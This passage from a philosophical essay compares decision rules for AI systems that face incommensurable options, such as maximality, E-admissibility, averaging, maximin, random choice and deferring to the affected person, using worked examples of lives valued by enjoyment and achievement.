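M needs a weight of at most one third to match A and at least two thirds to match B, so no weight lets it match both. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, note that researchers had thought E-admissibility harder to compute than the other filters because it isn't a matter of comparing options in pairs. Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli had already found the basis of a faster method, but it attracted little notice until Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, and Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, arrived at it independently. The method needs only one program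 per option, so 100 options take 100 programs, although each program contains 99 comparisons. The amount of computation is therefore no reason to prefer maximality.

Sequences of choices take much more computation, because the system has to compare whole plans. Kikuti and colleagues give the example of a choice between two actions that can depend on which of 16 situations has arisen, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to make that one choice. The system can compare fewer plans by working backwards from the last choice and discarding bad partial plans. Under maximality and E-admissibility, this leaves the same plans as comparing all of them at the start.

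But the system can't save effort by recording only the range of scores that each later choice could bring. The ranges for B and B− overlap, so they don't show that B− is determinately worse. The system also has to use the same weights throughout a plan. In one of the paper's examples, E-admissibility keeps three of twelve plans if an unknown probability is the same at every step, but eleven if it can differ between steps.

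Indeterminate probabilities also make the computation harder, because they multiply along each path and the programs may stop being linear. In the paper's experiments, such programs took minutes with only five uncertain events and often failed to converge. Indeterminate weights are easier to handle. If the probabilities are precise, each plan has a definite average amount of enjoyment and of achievement, so the programs stay linear.

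A system that needs only one acceptable plan can avoid most of this work. It can take any acceptable weight and use ordinary planning to find the best plan under that weight. This plan is E-admissible by definition, but the difficulty is then to justify the choice of weight.

### How the rules do on the tests

Supervaluationist permissibility and maximality both rule out B−, but neither always selects an action. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, proposes a similar system. It would contain several reward models with slightly different weights and prefer one option to another only when every model ranks it higher. With models at 0.3 and 0.7, it would prefer B to B− and mark A versus B and A versus B− as hard choices, so it would pass the small-improvement test. Wang hasn't built the system and expects it to be slower and more expensive than one with a single reward. It would still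 need a rule for the hard choices.

Developers already train systems on several objectives at once. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the aim as finding the Pareto set, the policies that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another. This filter is usually too weak because it allows almost any exchange rate between objectives. Wang observes that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be in the Pareto set, though nobody finds that choice hard. Maximality with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 allows only exchange rates within the limits that people accept.

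Averaging the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 amounts to giving the two goods equal weight. The objection to averaging is that it treats A and B as equally good. An experiment in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) counts against one way of training with equal weights more than against equal weights themselves. Training a language model on an equally weighted sum of three rewards raised its score for helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.68, but lowered honesty from 0.30 to 0.29 and truthfulness from 0.19 to 0.15. A method that kept the rewards separate raised all three, to 0.64, 0.37 and 0.25. These scores also have a higher total, so they are better even when the three are weighted equally.

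Maximin has some appeal where safety is concerned. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* mentions a training method that keeps critical objectives such as safety above a required minimum. A minimum makes sense when nothing could make up for falling below it, but it suits ordinary goods less well. If every life had to contain at least 4 units of each good, only M would qualify, although a fair toss between A and B is better than M on every weight. A maximin system that may randomize would find that toss, since Utkin and Augustin show how to compute the best random mixture with one linear program. In their numerical example, the better of two actions is worth at least 3, and a mixture of both is worth at least 3.79.

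All of these rules do badly on the sixth test if the new lives contain a good that the designers left out. Suppose a life has 5 units each of enjoyment and achievement, like M, but 9 units of friendship, while A and B have 4 units of friendship each. A system that scores only enjoyment and achievement treats this life like M. If A and B are the alternatives, supervaluationist permissibility and averaging reject it, maximality keeps it, and maximin chooses it unless the system may randomize. Now suppose friendship has between 10 and 30 per cent of the total weight and the rest is divided as before. When enjoyment and achievement have equal weights, the new life scores 6.2 and A and B score 5.4 each if friendship has 30 per cent, but the new life scores 5.4 and they score 5.8 each if it has 10 per cent.

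No rule can detect this omission from the scores, because every original sharpening gives the life the same score as M. The system needs a separate check, such as asking the person whether its description of her options leaves out anything important. Once the designers widen the set of sharpenings, the two filters can leave the comparison undecided. To use averaging, the designers must decide how much weight to give the new sharpenings. Under maximin, the most extreme of the new sharpenings may determine the choice.

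| Test | Supervaluationist permissibility | Maximality | Averaging | Maximin | Rules with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be computed | Yes, with n programs | Yes, with up to n² − n | Yes, with one score per option | Yes, with one program per option | Yes for single choices, but comparing whole plans can be slow |
| Always yields an action | No, it leaves A and B | No, it leaves A, B and M | Yes, except for exact ties | Yes, except for exact ties | Only once earlier choices have settled the matter |
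| Avoids determinately worse options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids determinate loss over a sequence | Only if it judges whole plans and keeps to them | Only if it judges whole plans and keeps to them | Yes, on a fixed scale | Yes, but it can miss gains | Yes, but securing gains takes planning |
| Hides no value judgement | Depends on what breaks the tie | Depends on what breaks the tie | No, the spread of weights decides | No, the scale and the extreme weights decide | An arbitrary early choice can decide later ones |
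| Copes with unfamiliar lives | Only with a wider set | Only with a wider set | Only with a wider set and new proportions | Only with a wider set, and cautiously | Only if it reopens the set |

### The Specification Trap objection

The filters' weakness on the second test underlies a general objection. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, accepts that keeping a set of undominated options represents conflicting values better than a single score does. But the system still has to act. It can weight the values, which assumes the common measure that the set was meant to avoid. It can break ties arbitrarily, which Spizzirri thinks gives up the claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can defer to people each time, which "does not scale" and treats what they happen to choose as evidence of what is right.

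Spizzirri is right that a filter doesn't complete the decision. But a system that rejects B− and then picks arbitrarily between A and B still acts consistently with every determinate truth about which life is better. On the vagueness view, there is no further fact about the two lives that the pick could get wrong. Picking arbitrarily would be a failure of alignment only if people's values included an objection to it.

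Spizzirri's alternative is a system whose values keep developing through contact with people. Spizzirri concedes that this system would also have to choose between conflicting values, though it could choose differently in each context and revise its approach later. The objection therefore applies to any system that acts, and the important question is how good the available ways of making that choice are.

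### Fixed defaults

A developer can choose one weight and use it whenever the filter leaves more than one option. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that one shared model, given the desired trade-off in its prompt, offered a range of trade-offs similar to that of separately trained models. Developers therefore don't have to fix the weight during training, but someone still has to supply it. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) notes that developers often set weights by trial and error, and that small changes can drastically alter a system's behaviour. For the lives, moving the weight on enjoyment from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the choice from B to A.

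For one person, either choice is acceptable. If the same system chooses for a million people, they all get A, though an arbitrary change in how it chooses would have given them all B. Nobody gets a life determinately worse than the alternative, but none of them has a life of high achievement.

Wang cites a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used US registry data to simulate hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. One policy ranks every patient by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once someone sets the penalty, the policy determines the ranking in every later case. The researchers identified the policies that were worse than some other policy on every measure and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

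A default is easier to defend in organ allocation than in personal advice. Patients compete for the same organs, so they have reason to want one rule that treats similar cases alike. A published penalty is also easier to challenge than one built into a trained model.

### Random choice

Randomizing avoids giving everyone the same life only if the system draws separately for each person. If it makes a fair draw between A and B for each of a million people, the number who get each life will usually be within a thousand of 500,000. If it makes one draw and applies it to everyone, they all get the same life, as they would under a default.

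Separate draws also make the overall result less sensitive to the weights. If everyone gets A, the average score is anywhere from 4.8 to 7.2, depending on the weight. If half get A and half get B, the average is 6 on every weight. This gives a new reason to reject M. Maximality, applied to one person at a time, permits the system to give everyone M, for an average of 5. If we can add up welfare across people, that is determinately worse than an even mixture of A and B, by a total of a million points for a million people.

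Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that whether a machine may toss a coin depends on why the choice is difficult. As far as the comparison between the options goes, a coin toss is always permissible if it is indeterminate which option is better, and never permissible if the options are on a par. A designer who accepts the vagueness view can therefore allow random choice, but might still avoid it when the stakes are high. Williams thinks that tossing a coin to decide who does forced labour would be callous even if the question is indeterminate.

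Wang adds that randomizing is fast, uses few resources and is perhaps fair, but weakens the link between the system's internal state and what it does. If some AI systems should be accountable for their choices, randomizing partly relieves them of that accountability. This matters less if the developers are accountable for the system, since they decided that it should randomize and which options it could draw from.

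### Asking the person affected

Chang favours a system that recognizes hard choices and passes them to people. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a 2025 talk in which Chang contrasted people, who can commit to an option or drift into it, with machines that can only report that one option is better or that the two are equal. She says in Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) that machines can't make such commitments for people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project she leads to design systems that handle hard choices.

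One can think that asking is a good idea without accepting Chang's view of commitment. If A and B are both acceptable lives for someone, she has a strong claim to decide which one she lives. This also answers Spizzirri's worry about treating choices as evidence, because the system is asking her to make a decision about her own life, and her answer doesn't need to show that A is better.

Asking works only if the system can tell when to ask. Wang points out that a model's uncertainty about which option to output isn't a reliable signal, because the model may be just as uncertain when the options are equally good or when it lacks information. A better signal is that acceptable weights rank the options differently. A system that asked whenever this happened might still ask too often, since even A and M are incommensurate.

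How easily a system serving millions of people can refer hard choices to a person depends on the setting. An assistant already talking to someone can easily ask her. A self-driving car can't hand over every hard choice about how to share risk between road users, and a policy for allocating livers has no single affected person to ask. Wang considers a system that would settle hard choices by changing its own objectives, as people do when they reconsider their priorities. Wang knows of no technology that can do this the way people can, and warns that this ability could make systems harder to understand and more likely to pursue the wrong goals.

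A system that asks everyone in the same way could also push a large group in one direction, because people who are torn may be easily swayed by wording or by which option comes first. Spizzirri describes a related danger, in which users who trust an assistant approve things they would never have approved without that relationship. Varying the order of the options could reduce the first effect, but it would be harder to know whether trust had shaped a user's answer.

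### Leaving things as they are

A cautious system could make a change only when the change is determinately an improvement. When a single choice affects only one person, this rule never makes anything determinately worse. However, the rule depends on what counts as the present state, and sometimes there is no present state to keep. A school leaver choosing a career has no current career, and a donated liver has to go to someone.

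A cautious system can also give up determinate gains when it makes decisions for many people. Suppose Ann and Ben both have M. The system could give Ann 1.5 more units of enjoyment and 1 less of achievement, and give Ben 1.5 more units of achievement and 1 less of enjoyment. Neither change is determinately an improvement for that person, so a cautious system makes neither. But the two together would raise the total score by 0.5 on every weight, so with a million such pairs the system gives up half a million points.

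This case has the same structure as the two changes to M, except that the changes are spread across people instead of time. Remembering each person's past choices wouldn't prevent the loss, since Ann and Ben each face only one choice. A system could avoid the loss by judging all the changes together, or by using the same weight for everyone. It is less clear that it should do so than in the case of one person, because on some weights either Ann or Ben ends up worse off, and the other's gain doesn't compensate that person. The argument for making both changes is therefore stronger for public policy than for an assistant advising Ann and Ben separately.

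### An assistant over several meetings

Suppose an assistant advises many people who all follow its advice. At the first meeting, each person can have any of the four lives. At the second, she can keep her life or switch between A and B. At the third, no one can switch to B any more, but those living A can switch to B−.

An assistant that forgets earlier meetings can use E-admissibility at each one and break ties by drawing a fresh weight between 0.3 and 0.7. At the first meeting, it never recommends B− or M, and half the people go to A and half to B. At the second, the new draw moves some people between A and B but leaves about half in each life. At the third, it recommends B− to about 44 per cent of the people living A. The assistant passes the third test at every meeting but fails the fourth, because about 218,000 out of a million people end up with B− when all of them could have had B.

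A cautious forgetful assistant would leave people in A at the third meeting, and a fixed default would never move anyone from A to B−. Random choice causes the problem because it uses a new weight each time. Asking people doesn't remove the problem, because those who are torn may also answer differently from one meeting to the next.

The assistant could remember which lives each person turned down and never recommend anything worse than one of them. Everyone living A turned down B, so the assistant would advise nobody to take B−. This rule still lets people switch between A and B at the second meeting. Williams's procedure also prevents the loss, but it keeps only the weights that fit the first choice, so someone sent to A will normally stay there.

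The simpler rule has a further advantage for an assistant. If the assistant recommends A to someone at random, she has not decided that enjoyment matters more than achievement, but an assistant following Williams's procedure would advise her on unrelated choices as if she had. The problem is much worse if the assistant shares its memory between users. A single random recommendation of A to the first person would exclude all weights below 0.5 for everyone, and a million people would then get A. The assistant should therefore keep a separate record for each person.

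The record should restrict the assistant's arbitrary choices more tightly than it restricts the person. Suppose someone living A comes to the third meeting and has decided, on reflection, that achievement matters much more to her than she thought. By that standard B− is better than A, and B is no longer available. The assistant should tell her that B− is a slightly worse version of a life she turned down, and help her take it if she still wants it. On Chang's view, the assistant should also record whether she had committed to A or merely drifted into it.

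Someone may also ask for M. The assistant can truthfully tell her that on every acceptable weight either A or B is better than M, although it is indeterminate which. If she still wants M, she may value a balance between enjoyment and achievement for its own sake. No weight from 0.3 to 0.7 accounts for that value, so her request gives the assistant a reason to reconsider its set of sharpenings before advising her against M.
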